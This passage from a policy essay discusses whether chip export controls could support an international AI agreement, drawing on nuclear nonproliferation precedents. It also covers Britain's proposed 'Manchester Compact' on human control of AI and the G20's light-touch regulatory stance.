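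Chips also give suppliers less lasting leverage than nuclear fuel does. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, whereas a data centre can keep running its chips for years after deliveries stop. Suppliers could threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but they could not easily disable those already delivered. Licences built into the hardware would make that easier, but they would also make buyers much more suspicious.

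The most serious breach would come from the exporters. An American president who wanted a trade deal could license chips for a country without a certificate, much as the NSG made an exception for India. The treaty could make certificates a binding condition of export, but then the coalition's members would have to ratify it, which would make the arrangement much slower. Withholding chips also would not restrain the United States itself, because American companies do not need an import certificate. Combining a coalition with a treaty body therefore works much better for inspecting buyers than for restraining the United States, the strongest supplier.

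### When the first stage becomes permanent

Critics of starting small doubt that founders will give up their privileges later. If chip suppliers begin with control over licences and data, a treaty that shares those powers offers them less than they already have. A coalition that works moderately well could also remove the pressure for a treaty. New members can also block later applicants. If India joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group before Pakistan, it could use the group's consensus rule to keep Pakistan out.

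Excluded states can develop the technology themselves and form their own partnerships. An American official who assessed the 1975 nuclear guidelines wrote that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" weapons development, according to the National Security Archive. Pakistan built its own enrichment plants, and a network around its scientist A. Q. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Chip controls give China a similar reason to build its own supply chain, and the World AI Cooperation Organization gives it a separate group of partners. Each year of separation would make a later merger more expensive, because companies and ministries would have invested in different standards.

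Admitting rivals early is also risky. Russia, as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, can now block additions to its control lists. Founders could reduce both risks by publishing entry conditions at the start, setting a date for treaty talks and making their own special powers expire. A later government could cancel a political promise to do these things, so a short binding agreement would be more reliable.

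### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to start from a much wider group. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI.

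The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries.

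None of this sets a compute limit or creates a treaty body, but independent checks could be a step towards one. If G20 governments agreed on what experts may examine, a coalition could make those checks a condition of chip exports, and a later treaty could make them compulsory. The G20 includes China, India and South Korea as well as the G7 countries. The Netherlands and Taiwan are not members, so a compute agreement would need a separate way to involve them.

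The G20's latest position leaves room for national regulators to review one another, as they do in finance, but little for an international inspectorate. In early September all its members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that the framework favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, although members still disagree about oversight and safety.

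Britain is also seeking international agreement before it has a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international safeguards first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting avoids setting national rules that a later agreement might contradict, but it leaves Britain without a working law to show other countries. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the G20 presidency gives Britain a chance to lead if it brings the United States and China on board. A compact that both could sign in 2027 would probably call for disclosure and testing long before it called for either country to stop a training run.
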